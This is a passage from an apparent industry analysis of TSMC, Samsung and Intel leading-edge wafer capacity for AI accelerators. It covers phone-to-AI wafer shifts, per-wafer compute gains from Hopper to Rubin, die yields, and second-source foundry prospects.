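TSMC's revenue also shows little sign of a collapse in phone orders. The dollar amounts below are the reported shares multiplied by total revenue across all nodes.

| Quarter of 2026 | Phones, share of revenue | Phones, $ billion | High-performance computing, share | High-performance computing, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26% | 9.3 | 61% | 21.9 |
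| Second | 22% | 8.8 | 66% | 26.5 |
| Third | 21% | 9.8 | 68% | 31.8 |

TSMC's high-performance computing category includes PC and ordinary server processors as well as AI chips, so these figures don't show how PC orders fared. TSMC's phone revenue lost share because computing grew so fast, but the revenue itself rose in the third quarter, when phone sales were at their worst.

TSMC may have sold fewer N3 wafers for phones even though its total phone revenue rose. Between the second and third quarters, phone revenue across all nodes grew by $1.0 billion, while N2 revenue grew by about $2.3 billion. TSMC doesn't publish how much of the N2 growth came from phones, but if it was more than about 43%, phone revenue from N3 and older nodes fell.

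The effect is also delayed. The processor in a phone sold in September comes from a wafer that entered the fab in the spring or earlier, before third-quarter sales were known. If phone companies cut orders in the autumn in response to the slump, the freed wafers would become accelerators around the middle of 2027. More wafers may be freed later, since IDC expects no recovery in phone sales before 2028 and TSMC said in October that it was planning cautiously for consumer markets in 2027.

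### Phones move to N2, and AI follows

Phone makers can also free up N3 wafers by moving to N2, even if they sell just as many phones. TrendForce attributed part of the 3 nm shortage to AI chips moving to 3 nm before most high-end phone and PC processors had moved to 2 nm. Chiam and colleagues expect much of the move to 2 nm to happen in 2027 and think the shortage is speeding it up.

If all the N3 phone processors moved to N2 and needed the same number of wafers, they would use about 36,000 a month, or 30 to 40% of the N2 capacity reported for the end of 2026. The move would free N3 wafers that Rubin could use, since its design can't be made on N2.

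The gain is smaller for AI as a whole because AMD's MI400 already needs N2 for its compute dies, and Nvidia's Feynman will use A16, which TSMC counts as part of the N2 family. Each N2 wafer used for phones is unavailable for these products. In March, the podcaster asked Patel whether TSMC would push Apple out of N2. TSMC's plan to more than double annual N2 capacity in 2027 should ease the conflict, but according to 张's transcript, the demand behind that plan comes from both phones and AI.

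N3 had an unusual history that later nodes may not repeat. Phone companies filled it first, and AI companies arrived about three years later, when many phone designs were due to leave the node. For A14, TSMC reports strong interest from both phone and AI customers two years before volume production. If both groups want the first wafers, AI companies can't count on taking over a large, mature production line from phone companies.

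### What a quarter of the phone wafers would make

SemiAnalysis calculated what TSMC could produce if it switched wafers from phone chips to accelerators in 2026. TSMC would use those wafers for either Rubins or TPUs, so the last two columns are alternatives.

| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Additional Rubins | Additional TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
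| 25% | 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

The 25% case implies 6.4 Rubin GPUs per wafer, while a calculation from die geometry and a moderate yield gives 15. The figures in the smaller case are rounded too heavily to provide a separate check.

The TPU column implies nearly 14 TPU v7s per wafer, more than twice the number of Rubins, although TPU v7 also has two compute dies. Google has not published the size of those dies. If they are close to 800 square millimetres each, 14 per wafer is about what ordinary yields would give, and the Rubin figure is unusually low. This would fit a calculation that counts the CPUs and switches in Rubin's rack as part of its wafer use, since TPUs link to each other directly without an equivalent of the NVLink switch.

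Supporting chips explain only part of the gap. Low early yields could explain the rest, since Rubin was new in 2026, while Google already had TPU v7 in production in 2025. But if the TPU's dies are much smaller, say 600 square millimetres, a wafer should make about 24 of them, and SemiAnalysis's TPU figure would be as low as its Rubin figure. That would suggest SemiAnalysis assumed cautious yields for both products. Part of the gap remains unexplained without SemiAnalysis's die sizes and yields.

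Whichever conversion is right, 109,000 wafers would add only 9 to 10% to the N3 wafers AI receives in 2026. Chiam and colleagues call the 25% case extreme, and the estimate above for the actual slump is about a third as large.

The extra dies would also need packaging and memory. According to Kandek, a gigawatt of Rubins needs 170,000 DRAM wafers, or about three for each N3 wafer, so the 25% case would require around 340,000. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% cut in consumer device shipments would free 27.7 billion gigabits of DRAM. HBM4 takes almost four times as much wafer area per bit, so the freed DRAM wafers could in principle make the HBM for about 3 million Rubins, more than four times as many as the logic wafers freed from phones would supply.

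Memory makers might not use the wafers to make HBM. Chiam and colleagues believe these companies had already planned for consumer shipments to fall by 10 to 15%, and servers also need more ordinary DRAM. Ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM sold under existing contracts, so accelerator companies would probably have to pay more for HBM to persuade memory makers to switch.

### How much is left to displace

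If AI has a share s of N3 wafers, taking all the rest would increase its supply by (1 − s)/s. That is a 69% increase at a share of 59%, but only 16% at a share of 86%. The table applies SemiAnalysis's shares to 1.9 million N3 wafers in 2026 and 2.4 million in 2027. The 2026 total is the midpoint of the estimate from press figures, and the 2027 total assumes an average of 200,000 wafers a month.

| | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
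|---|---|---|---|
| All N3 wafers | 1.90 million | 2.40 million | +0.50 million |
| AI | 1.12 million | 2.06 million | +0.94 million |
| Phones, PCs and other uses | 0.78 million | 0.34 million | −0.44 million |

On these figures, AI's supply of N3 wafers grows by 84% in 2027, while total N3 output grows by only 26%. Nearly half of AI's additional wafers are taken from other users, who are left with only 14% of output, so a shift of the same size can't happen again. If N3 output grew by another 26% in 2028 and AI kept its 86% share, AI's supply would also grow by 26%.

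TSMC could not easily give AI companies all of the remaining 340,000 wafers. Some go into cars, whose makers need the same chip for years, and some into phones and PCs that companies have already promised to customers. If AI companies took half, they would gain about 170,000 wafers, or 8%. By then, the larger pool of wafers they could take would be on N2, where phone companies are moving, but only accelerators designed for N2 could use it.

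## Getting more computing from each wafer

By 2027 AI companies will have few N3 wafers left to take from phone makers, but they can still get more computing from each wafer. From Hopper to Rubin, Nvidia raised the peak computing per square millimetre of compute die about ninefold. More transistors account for only a twofold gain. The rest came from using fewer bits per number, which will be hard to repeat.

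### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin compared

Accelerators mostly work with numbers of 16, 8 or 4 bits. Arithmetic on shorter numbers is less precise but needs smaller circuits, so a chip can do more of it per second. Chip makers also quote "sparse" rates, which assume the chip can skip part of the work. The table uses dense rates, which assume no skipping. Hopper's and Blackwell's areas and transistor counts come from *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024), and the newer chips' computing rates come from Nvidia's specifications for the GB200 and Rubin racks. A petaflop (PFLOPS) is 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a teraflop (TFLOPS) is a thousandth of that.

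| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (GB200) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-die area, mm² | 814 | about 1,600 | about 1,600 |
| Transistors, billion | 80 | 208 | 336 |
| 16-bit rate, PFLOPS | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 8-bit rate, PFLOPS | 2.0 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit rate, PFLOPS | – | 10 | 35 |
| 16-bit TFLOPS per mm² | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Lowest-precision TFLOPS per mm² | 2.4 | 6.3 | 21.9 |

Computing per square millimetre doubled in four years at 16-bit precision. The next table splits the ninefold gain at the lowest precision into factors that multiply together.

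| Source of the gain | Hopper to Blackwell | Blackwell to Rubin | Hopper to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| More transistors per mm² | 1.32 | 1.62 | 2.14 |
| 16-bit computing per transistor | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Lowest format goes from 8 to 4 bits | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Extra width for 8-bit and 4-bit work | 1.00 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| Total | 2.6 | 3.5 | 9.0 |

Nvidia's Rubin does about as much 16-bit arithmetic per transistor as Hopper. In Blackwell, the generation between them, each redesigned processing unit does twice as much 16-bit work per clock cycle as a Hopper unit, but Blackwell has only 160 units, compared with 264 in two H100s.

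Rubin's architectural gain is limited to low-precision numbers. Chu and colleagues attribute its 3.5-fold gain at 4 bits to 40% more units, a 25% faster clock and a doubling of each unit's width. The wider units took little extra silicon, since Rubin's total transistor count divided by its number of units is only about 15% higher than Blackwell's. At 16 bits, the extra units and faster clock should have made Rubin 1.75 times as fast as Blackwell, but Nvidia's rating implies 1.6 times. Power may account for the difference, since SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* describes Nvidia's GPUs as power-limited and their peak rates as extremely hard to reach.

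These figures slightly overstate Rubin's computing per square millimetre, because the area excludes the chiplets that now hold its input/output circuits. If the chiplets added 200 square millimetres, the figure would be 11% lower. Yield could matter much more. A wafer that gives 15 Blackwells provides 37.5 petaflops at 16 bits, and one that gives 15 Rubins provides 60. If poor early yields cut the Rubins to nine, their wafer provides only 36 petaflops, and the gain from the new node disappears.

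Useful work can also grow faster or more slowly than the peak rate. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) analyses tests that the cloud company CoreWeave ran on a pre-production Rubin rack. It estimates that a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour to own and run, compared with $1.84 for a GB200 GPU, but that tokens (words or parts of words) cost about 1.5 times as much on the GB200 at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user. Each Rubin must therefore produce about 2.9 times as many tokens an hour as a GB200 GPU. At 200 tokens a second per user, the same calculation gives 5.8 times as many. Since the two GPUs have about the same compute-die area, these are also rough gains per square millimetre. Part of the improvement comes from HBM that is 2.8 times faster, rather than from the logic wafer. The tests used one older model, DeepSeek R1, and short exchanges.

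### Gains within a year

Better software can increase the output of chips already in use. At 150 tokens a second per user, Rubin's output per megawatt was about ten times that of a GB200 rack running 2025 software, but only two to four times that of a GB300 rack in July 2026 at similar speeds. The GB300's peak 4-bit rate is 50% higher than the GB200's, which explains part of the difference, but much of the rest probably came from better software. Rubin's software is still at an early stage, so its output per wafer should rise too.

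Operators can also change a GPU's power setting. Chu and colleagues report that running Rubin at 2,300 watts instead of 1,800 raises a rack's power use by 20% and its performance by much less. The higher setting still makes sense for an operator with spare electricity but too few chips. Several large operators and AI labs have run earlier GPUs at lower power settings because electricity was scarce or they wanted more work per watt. This saves power but requires more chips, and so more wafers, for the same work.

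**Selling partly faulty dies** is already normal practice. A full H100 die has 144 processing units, but the main version ships with 132 switched on, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*. AMD does the same with the MI455X, the MI400-series accelerator it launched in July 2026. It switches off two of the 34 units on each compute die, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (2026).

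If the units cover 60% of the H100's die and the spares can absorb any defect there, then at 0.1 defects per square centimetre the share of dies that Nvidia can sell would rise from 51% to 74%. Each die loses 8% of its computing, but the wafer would still provide about a third more overall.

Nvidia and AMD already get most of this gain, but they could also sell weaker dies. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a vendor's blog post, says that Nvidia sells some dies that can't run 132 units as a version with 114. If such a version made another five dies in every hundred usable, total computing would rise by about 6%. Dies already in stock could go on sale within months. The drawback is that the product would be slower, and customers may not want to mix it with full-speed chips in one rack.

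### Keeping products on N5 lines

Continuing to make Blackwell is another option that needs no new design. The whole rack can avoid N3, since even Blackwell's NVLink switch, a die of more than 800 square millimetres, uses the same 4NP process as the GPU. But TSMC is converting N5 tools to N3, so each N5 wafer kept for Blackwell may reduce N3 output later.

Whether converting N5 tools to N3 gives more computing depends on yield and number format. The table compares Rubin with the GB300's GPU, which Nvidia rates at 15 petaflops for dense 4-bit work, on the assumption that tools for ten N5 wafers can make seven N3 wafers after conversion.

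| Rubins per N3 wafer, against 15 Blackwells per N5 wafer | Change in 16-bit computing | Change in 4-bit computing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | +12% | +63% |
| 9 | −33% | −2% |

Converting production from Blackwell to Rubin is clearly better for 4-bit work once Rubin's yields are mature. If yields are poor, conversion gains nothing and TSMC also loses output while it changes the tools, which is a reason to keep Blackwell in production while Rubin's yields improve. The main drawback of keeping Blackwell is in the data centre, where a Rubin rack produces about twice as much per megawatt as a GB300 rack at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user. Keeping Blackwell therefore suits buyers who have electricity to spare.

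### Giving up precision

A designer can rework a chip to do more computing with low-precision numbers without moving to a new node. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia did this with the B300, cutting high-precision circuits to make room for more 4-bit ones on the same 4NP process. Throughput rose by 50% for 4-bit numbers but fell by more than 90% for 8-bit integers. Customers whose software relied on the removed circuits got less computing from each wafer.

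Models tolerate 4-bit arithmetic surprisingly well. Tirumala and Wong report that Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model scored 81.1 on a general-knowledge test in both 16-bit and 4-bit form. However, this is a single test, run by the company selling the chip, on a model that was already trained. Training is usually more sensitive to lost precision.

Another halving would take the format to 2 bits, where each number can have only four values. Rubin has a mode that stores model weights in about 3 bits each, but the chip looks up an 8-bit value for each weight before multiplying. Ibarra and colleagues show that this mode reduces the memory a model needs. It doesn't provide the faster arithmetic that a true 3-bit circuit might.

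Nvidia is now turning to sparsity, which speeds up a chip by skipping part of the calculation. It rates Rubin at 50 petaflops when the chip can skip enough, 43% above its rate for the full calculation. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia showed accuracy staying close to that of the full calculation across several benchmarks. Software makers found little use for Nvidia's earlier version, which required them to prune and retrain models. The new version works while the model runs, so they could adopt it faster, but CoreWeave's tests don't appear to have used it.

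### Splitting a design between N2 and N3

Memory cells and the circuits that drive external links shrink less than ordinary logic when a designer moves to a new node, so putting them on an older node saves scarce wafers and takes only modestly more area. If they take up 30% of an 800 square millimetre N3 die, moving them elsewhere leaves 560 square millimetres. At the middle defect density, a wafer would then give about 57 good dies instead of 32. This gain of nearly 80% comes partly from the smaller area and partly from better yield.

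AMD's MI455X combines dies made on different process nodes. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* describes eight compute dies on N2, stacked on two larger dies that hold the cache, memory controllers and internal network. TSMC makes the larger dies and two separate input/output dies on N3P. According to ServeTheHome, mixing nodes lets AMD balance performance against cost and wafer availability.

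AMD has not published the die sizes, but the compute dies sit on top of the cache dies and can't cover a larger area than them, so at least half of the package's leading-edge silicon must be on N3. For illustration, we assume 130 square millimetres for each compute die and 700 for each cache die.

| Design, leaving out the input/output dies | N2 area, mm² | N3 area, mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on N2 | 2,440 | 0 |
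| AMD's split | 1,040 | 1,400 |
| Cache dies on N6 instead | 1,040 | 0 |

The split reduces the N2 area by 57%, but each accelerator then needs nearly as much N3 area as the GPU dies in a Rubin. AMD's previous generation, the MI350 series, used 3 nm for its compute dies and 6 nm for its base dies, according to Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025 AMD Boosts Infinity Fabric* (2025). Moving the base dies to N3P added to demand for N3 just as N3 capacity became scarce. Leaving them on N6 would have avoided that, but they would probably have used more power and had less room for the faster memory connections.

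In return, AMD got a much more capable chip. The MI455X has 320 billion transistors, up from 185 billion. ServeTheHome credits N2 for much of the increase, though the base dies' move from N6 to N3P must also have helped. AMD says the chip has four times its predecessor's peak rate at 4 and 8 bits, and up to twice in other formats. So AMD, like Nvidia, made its largest gains on short numbers.

Other designers could move cache and input/output circuits to N5 or N6, but those lines also have other uses, such as making Blackwell and supporting N3. Nvidia has not done this with its Vera CPU, whose chiplets are made on N3P like the main die.

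### Smaller dies

The yield advantage of smaller dies shrinks when large dies have spare units. Without spares, a wafer of 100 square millimetre dies provides 2.2 times as much good silicon as a wafer of 800 square millimetre dies at the middle defect density. If spares can repair defects in 60% of either die's area, the ratio falls to 1.6.

Nvidia still prefers the largest dies it can make. Tirumala and Wong argue that connections within a die are the densest and fastest and use the least energy. AMD's MI455X shows one drawback of dividing a chip. According to Chips and Cheese, a processing unit on one half can't use the cache on the other, although the two halves exchange data at about 14 terabytes a second.

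ServeTheHome points out that AMD is accepting more chances for a bad connection in the package in exchange for fewer bad dies. If each die had a 99.5% chance of joining correctly, a package with two dies would succeed 99% of the time and one with twelve about 94%. On the MI455X, each failed package could waste 12 stacks of HBM.

Splitting a design into smaller dies requires a new chip, new packaging and months of testing. Since most companies finalise their designs one to three years ahead, a company starting at the end of 2026 could get little relief before 2028. A B300-style revision on a familiar node should be quicker, but it still requires new masks and a full fabrication cycle.

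### What newer nodes will add

TSMC gives density gains for a typical chip that mixes logic, memory and other circuits. N3E fits about 30% more into the same area than N5. N2 fits at least 15% more than N3E, and TSMC expects A14 to fit close to 20% more than N2. Moving from N3E to A14 would add about 38%. A13, due in 2029, is a slightly shrunken version of A14 that reduces die area by about another 6%. Nvidia's gain from Blackwell to Rubin was 62%, but Nvidia changed the mix of circuits on the compute dies, so that figure isn't directly comparable.

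TSMC says N2 uses 25 to 30% less power than N3E at the same speed, and it gives the same range for A14 over N2. This allows 33 to 43% more computing per watt at each step, about twice the gain per square millimetre. New nodes will therefore help operators short of electricity more than those short of chips.

If computing per wafer grows more slowly, the number of wafers has to grow faster. The table shows how many more wafers the industry would need to make ten times as much computing.

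| Growth in computing per wafer | Basis | Increase in wafers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 times | Hopper to Rubin, lowest precision | 1.1 times |
| 2.1 times | Hopper to Rubin, 16 bits | 4.9 times |
| 2.8 times | N3E to A14 density, plus one doubling from design | 3.6 times |
| 1.4 times | N3E to A14 density alone | 7.2 times |

The estimate in the last row is pessimistic because it leaves out faster transistors. TSMC offers 10 to 15% more speed at each step to designers who give up the power saving. That would raise the 1.4 to at most 1.8, and designers would still need more than five times as many wafers. To repeat the result in the first row, they would need a more than sixfold gain from architecture and number formats, in addition to the gain from density.

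TSMC's forecasts also point to many more wafers. In January it expected revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a mid-to-high 50s percent a year over five years, and in July Wei said the outlook had become stronger. Because TSMC sells wafers, that growth must come from more wafers, higher prices or more packaging, however much computing its customers get from each wafer. Wei also expects N2 to be a larger and longer-lasting node than N3, and A14 to be larger still.

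## What Samsung, Intel and new entrants can supply

AI companies will need many more leading-edge wafers even if they keep getting more computing from each one. Samsung and Intel both run 2 nm-class production lines, but in 2027 they could probably offer outside designers of AI chips no more than 8,000 wafers a month between them. The estimate for 2028 is about 6,000 to 45,000 a month. TSMC's reported plans would add roughly 100,000 a month in each of those years. Samsung and Intel's contribution is small because a chip designed for TSMC can't be made on another company's line, and because they need most of their capacity for other products.

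### Why a design can't simply move

A chip begins as code that describes what its circuits do, and engineers can take much of this code to any foundry. Physical design then ties the chip to one process. Engineers build the logic from the foundry's library of small standard circuits, place millions of them on the die, wire them together and check that signals arrive on time. The layout must also follow the foundry's design rules, which limit the width, spacing and direction of features, and a layout that follows TSMC's rules would break Samsung's.

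Accelerators also contain blocks that the designer licenses from other companies, such as the circuits that drive HBM and high-speed links. Suppliers have to redesign these blocks for each process and test them on real silicon, so a foundry with few customers tends to have fewer of them available. A company moving from TSMC's N3 to 18A, Intel's 2 nm-class process, would also have to redesign the chip's power wiring, because 18A brings power in through the back of the wafer. TSMC will do this for the first time with A16.

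The designer usually orders test chips to see how the new process behaves before committing a product to it. The designer then finishes the layout and releases it for mask-making, a step called tape-out. The first wafers come back months later, often with errors that require new masks. Yields start low again because engineers have to learn which patterns in this chip tend to fail on this production line. The times in the table are rough assumptions, except for the half-year from wafer to accelerator.

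| Step in moving a design | Months |
|---|---|
| Test chips and licensed blocks | 6–12 |
| Physical design and checking | 9–12 |
| Tape-out to first chips | 4–5 |
| Testing and correction | 4–9 |
| First production wafers to finished accelerators | 6 |

A company that starts in January 2027, runs the first two steps side by side and has no trouble would get its first accelerators in late 2028. If it runs the steps one after another and each takes the longer time, it would get them in the second half of 2030. Supply in 2027 and most of 2028 therefore depends on designs that are already under way.

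Wei, TSMC's chief executive, gave a longer estimate on the July call. He said a customer needs about five years to understand a foundry's technology, try it with test chips, prepare capacity with the foundry and ramp up production. Wei has an interest in making the move sound hard, and his estimate includes the time to prepare capacity. A chip designer that joins an existing production line should need less time.

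Tesla is having its AI5 chip made by both Samsung and TSMC. *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Samsung's version reached tape-out in July, several months after TSMC's. Tesla had signed its large contract with Samsung a year earlier, so if volume production follows in 2027, the process will have taken about two years. But Samsung had already made chips for Tesla's earlier cars, and the fab for the new contract was already under construction.

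The cost of moving a chip design to another foundry matters less than the time it takes. If a move repeats a quarter to a half of the $540 million that McKinsey estimates for designing a 5 nm chip, it costs $135 million to $270 million. The higher figure adds $27,000 per wafer when spread over 10,000 wafers, which roughly doubles the wafer price, and $2,700 when spread over 100,000. An accelerator company could recover the money quickly. At six and a half Rubins per wafer and an assumed $30,000 per Rubin, each wafer brings in almost $200,000, so sales from about 1,400 extra wafers would match the $270 million. A designer of cheaper chips would find the move much harder to justify.

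### Samsung: a new fab, with a carmaker as its main customer

Samsung makes 2 nm processors for its own phones. The research firm Counterpoint projected in late 2025 that Samsung's 2 nm capacity would reach about 21,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, less than a quarter of the lowest press figure for TSMC's N2 lines at that date. Samsung's leading-edge output is unlikely to be much larger than Counterpoint's figure, based on a rough check against revenue. Samsung's 5.9% share of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was worth about $1.05 billion a month. At an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer, 21,000 wafers would account for 40% of that, a large share for a company that also sells many older chips.

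Most of the growth should come from Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas. In June, Rißka (*TSMC, Samsung und Intel*) expected its first chips from 2027. By September, production had been moved up, a change that Farooqui (2026) linked to Tesla's chips in *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early*. Wafers that entered the line that month would finish between December and February, so even an early start adds little before 2027. An early start also doesn't show that the fab can make chips in volume at a good yield. In October, Liang (2026) wrote in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that Tesla's delivery schedule and possible 2 nm orders from Broadcom depended on Taylor's yields and steady output.

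Samsung's firmest evidence of outside demand is its Tesla contract, which is worth $16.5 billion and runs to the end of 2033. If the contract covered only wafers, at $20,000 each, it would buy 825,000, or about 10,000 a month from 2027. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called the sum a minimum and said that Samsung's Taylor plant will make AI6, the chip after AI5.

Few of these wafers will become data-centre accelerators, at least at first. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) describes AI5 as a chip for self-driving systems. A Samsung engineer reported its tape-out in a LinkedIn post that he later deleted. Tesla wants to use later chips for training AI models as well as in cars and robots, and those would count as accelerators. Until then, AI5 helps with accelerator capacity indirectly, because each one Samsung makes is one Tesla doesn't need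 from TSMC.

Samsung makes only one data-centre accelerator in volume, Nvidia's LPU, which is a 4 nm chip. Nvidia reportedly plans to move a later version to TSMC. Samsung also made Nvidia's 2020 gaming GPUs, but Nvidia returned to TSMC for the next generation.

Interest from the cloud companies is newer and less firm. *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026) reported on 2 December that Amazon and Google were considering Samsung because TSMC was short of 2 nm capacity. If either company began physical design in early 2027, it would get few finished chips before 2029.

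Samsung can afford to expand because memory makers are earning extraordinary profits, which an analyst on the July call raised as a threat to TSMC. But memory also competes with Samsung's own foundry business for cleanroom space. Rißka notes that most of Samsung's fabs are suited only to memory and that the company was very slow to expand the rest. While memory is so profitable, Samsung gains more by using a new cleanroom for DRAM than for a foundry line whose yields are still unproven. More DRAM could also help the supply of accelerators by easing the HBM shortage.

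### Intel: a modern process that its own processors fill

Intel makes its own PC and server processors on 18A. An improved version, 18A-P, entered risk production in June 2026. Risk production means making small batches to prove the process before volume production (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). 18A-P accepts designs made for 18A, so moving a design from 18A to 18A-P is far easier than moving it to another foundry. Intel planned to introduce 18A-P in its own products by the end of 2026 (박, 2026, *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*). 권 (2026), in *인텔 "1.8나노급 18A-P 공정, 외부 고객사 확보"*, expects production to begin in earnest in 2027. The next node, 14A, is due in volume in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*).

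Intel has no obvious surplus to sell. In October its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said he was disappointed that the company had failed to meet strong demand in the third quarter, and he warned that keeping up with demand for server processors would stay difficult (Martin, 2026, *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*). Tan's "immediate priority" was to increase the supply of Xeon, Intel's own server processor (Martin, 2026, *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*). Intel is partly responsible for the shortage. James (2026) points out in *Intel's fab roadmap examined* that the company cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity.

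Intel's foundry earns little of its revenue from outside customers. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) gives the foundry's revenue as $6.7 billion for the quarter, including sales to the rest of Intel. The company's total revenue was $16.5 billion, of which its two main product groups brought in $15.4 billion. The remaining $1.1 billion or so covers the foundry's outside sales and all of Intel's other businesses, so outside customers provided at most a sixth of the foundry's revenue, and probably much less.

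A slump in PC sales could free up some wafers. Revenue from Intel's PC group fell by 5%, and Intel expects the slowdown to last at least through the first half of 2027. But the supply shortage caused part of this weakness, and Intel would first use any 18A wafers that PCs no longer need for server processors.

On 18 November Tan announced that Intel had signed its first outside customer for 18A. Intel's technology chief, Pushkar Ranade, then specified that the customer would use 18A-P. According to *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026), Intel has not disclosed the customer's name, the size of the order, the revenue it expects or a production date. The customer may not be the first, because the Japanese designer Socionext said in August that it would use 18A-P, and Intel announced in 2024 that Microsoft and Amazon would have chips made on 18A. These earlier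 announcements are a reason to wait for production before counting any wafers from the new deal.

The unnamed customer may want Intel to make chips other than accelerators. In 凤凰网's *英特尔代工业务迎来关键里程碑！陈立武：18A芯片工艺签下首家外部客户* (2026), the analyst Ben Bajarin suggests the customer could be Nvidia, Apple or one of the large cloud companies. He says Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all struggling to get enough capacity from TSMC for their CPUs, so it is reasonable for them to get some elsewhere. Other reports have linked Apple to 18A-P for Mac processors, but neither Apple nor Intel has confirmed a deal.

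Intel has unusual political support. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, using grants it had awarded but not yet paid. The government can buy a further 5% if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry, which discourages a sale. A month later, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, but without committing to use its fabs. The foundry still lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the foundry's work for outside customers as unfinished. Government money can keep the foundry open through such losses, but chip designers still need confidence in its yield.

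### What the reported yields mean for large dies

Tan said that 18A's yield was "now at 70%" but did not say how he measured it. Korean press reports around the start of 2026 put Samsung's 2 nm yield at roughly 50 to 60%, mainly for a phone processor. Neither figure is directly comparable with an accelerator's yield, because accelerator dies can be eight times as large as a phone processor. The table assumes that each reported yield applies to a die of 100 square millimetres, about the size of a phone processor, and uses the same defect model as before to estimate the yield of an 800 square millimetre die.

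| Yield of a 100 mm² die | Defects per cm² | Yield of an 800 mm² die | Good large dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 5% | 3 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 9% | 6 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 15% | 9 |
| 91%, the middle value used for TSMC | 0.10 | 51% | 32 |

On these assumptions, an 18A wafer would give fewer than a third as many reticle-sized dies as a TSMC wafer. If spare circuits absorbed 60% of the defects, Intel's yield on these dies would rise from 15% to 38%. These estimates depend on the die size that Tan's 70% refers to. If he meant a die of 400 square millimetres, 18A would have a defect density of about 0.10 and would already match a mature TSMC line.

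Musk has said that AI5 fills about half a reticle, so Taylor's results with it will be a much better test of Samsung than results with a phone processor. With the defect density from the 60% row, a die of that size would yield only 20%. Samsung would need a far higher yield to supply Tesla at a reasonable cost, and if it achieves that, accelerator designers will have a reason to take its process seriously.

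Small dies suit Samsung and Intel better for now. At a 70% yield, a wafer of 100 square millimetre dies gives three-quarters as many good dies as the same wafer from TSMC. The two companies could make chiplets, network chips and CPUs with modest yield losses while their yields on large dies improve. Poor yields would affect AMD's accelerators less than Nvidia's because each uses eight small compute dies, although AMD would still have to redesign those dies.

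### Orders, talks and shipped wafers

Reports about second sources often mix chips in production with evaluations that may come to nothing. The table separates them.

| Customer | Foundry and process | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, LPU | Samsung 4 nm | In production, but not leading-edge |
| Tesla, AI5 | Samsung 2 nm | Taped out for Taylor; mainly for cars |
| Tesla, AI6 | Samsung 2 nm | Under contract |
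| Unnamed | Intel 18A-P | Signed; product and volume unknown |
| Socionext | Intel 18A-P | Announced in August; new chips in development |
| Amazon, Google | Samsung 2 nm | Reportedly considering it |
| Broadcom | Samsung 2 nm | Possible orders, dependent on yield |
| Apple | Intel 18A-P | Reported, unconfirmed |
| Eight large companies | Intel 14A | Reportedly evaluating it |

The last row comes from TechSpot, which lists Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm as reportedly evaluating 14A. They include nearly every large buyer of leading-edge wafers. But an evaluation commits a company to very little, and it helps in negotiations with TSMC even if no product follows. Neither Samsung nor Intel appears to have shipped production wafers at 3 nm or below for another company's data-centre accelerator.

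Microsoft signed a separate agreement with Intel the same day Tan announced the 18A-P customer. It covers several years of Xeon supply and the use of Intel's EMIB packaging for Microsoft's own chips. The packaging requires no Intel logic wafers, and the Xeon supply commits future Intel capacity to Intel's own products.

Those Xeons may still be Intel's most useful contribution to accelerator supply before 2029. A cloud company that can't get enough CPUs from TSMC can buy Xeons without designing a chip. If Xeons replaced CPUs that would have used 5,000 N3 wafers a month, TSMC could use those wafers for about 32,000 Rubins, given enough packaging and memory. Intel can also free up N3 wafers by making more of its PC processors itself, since TSMC makes some of them on N3. Both routes require more 18A output than Intel has.

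### Terafab and Rapidus

Terafab is Musk's plan for a chipmaking complex to supply Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI. In August, *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) put the project's cost at $16.8 billion, about a quarter of what TSMC plans to spend in 2026. The illustrative cost used earlier was $20 billion for an N2 line of 50,000 wafers a month. At that rate, $16.8 billion would buy a line of about 42,000 wafers a month if Musk spent all of it on logic and could build as cheaply as TSMC.

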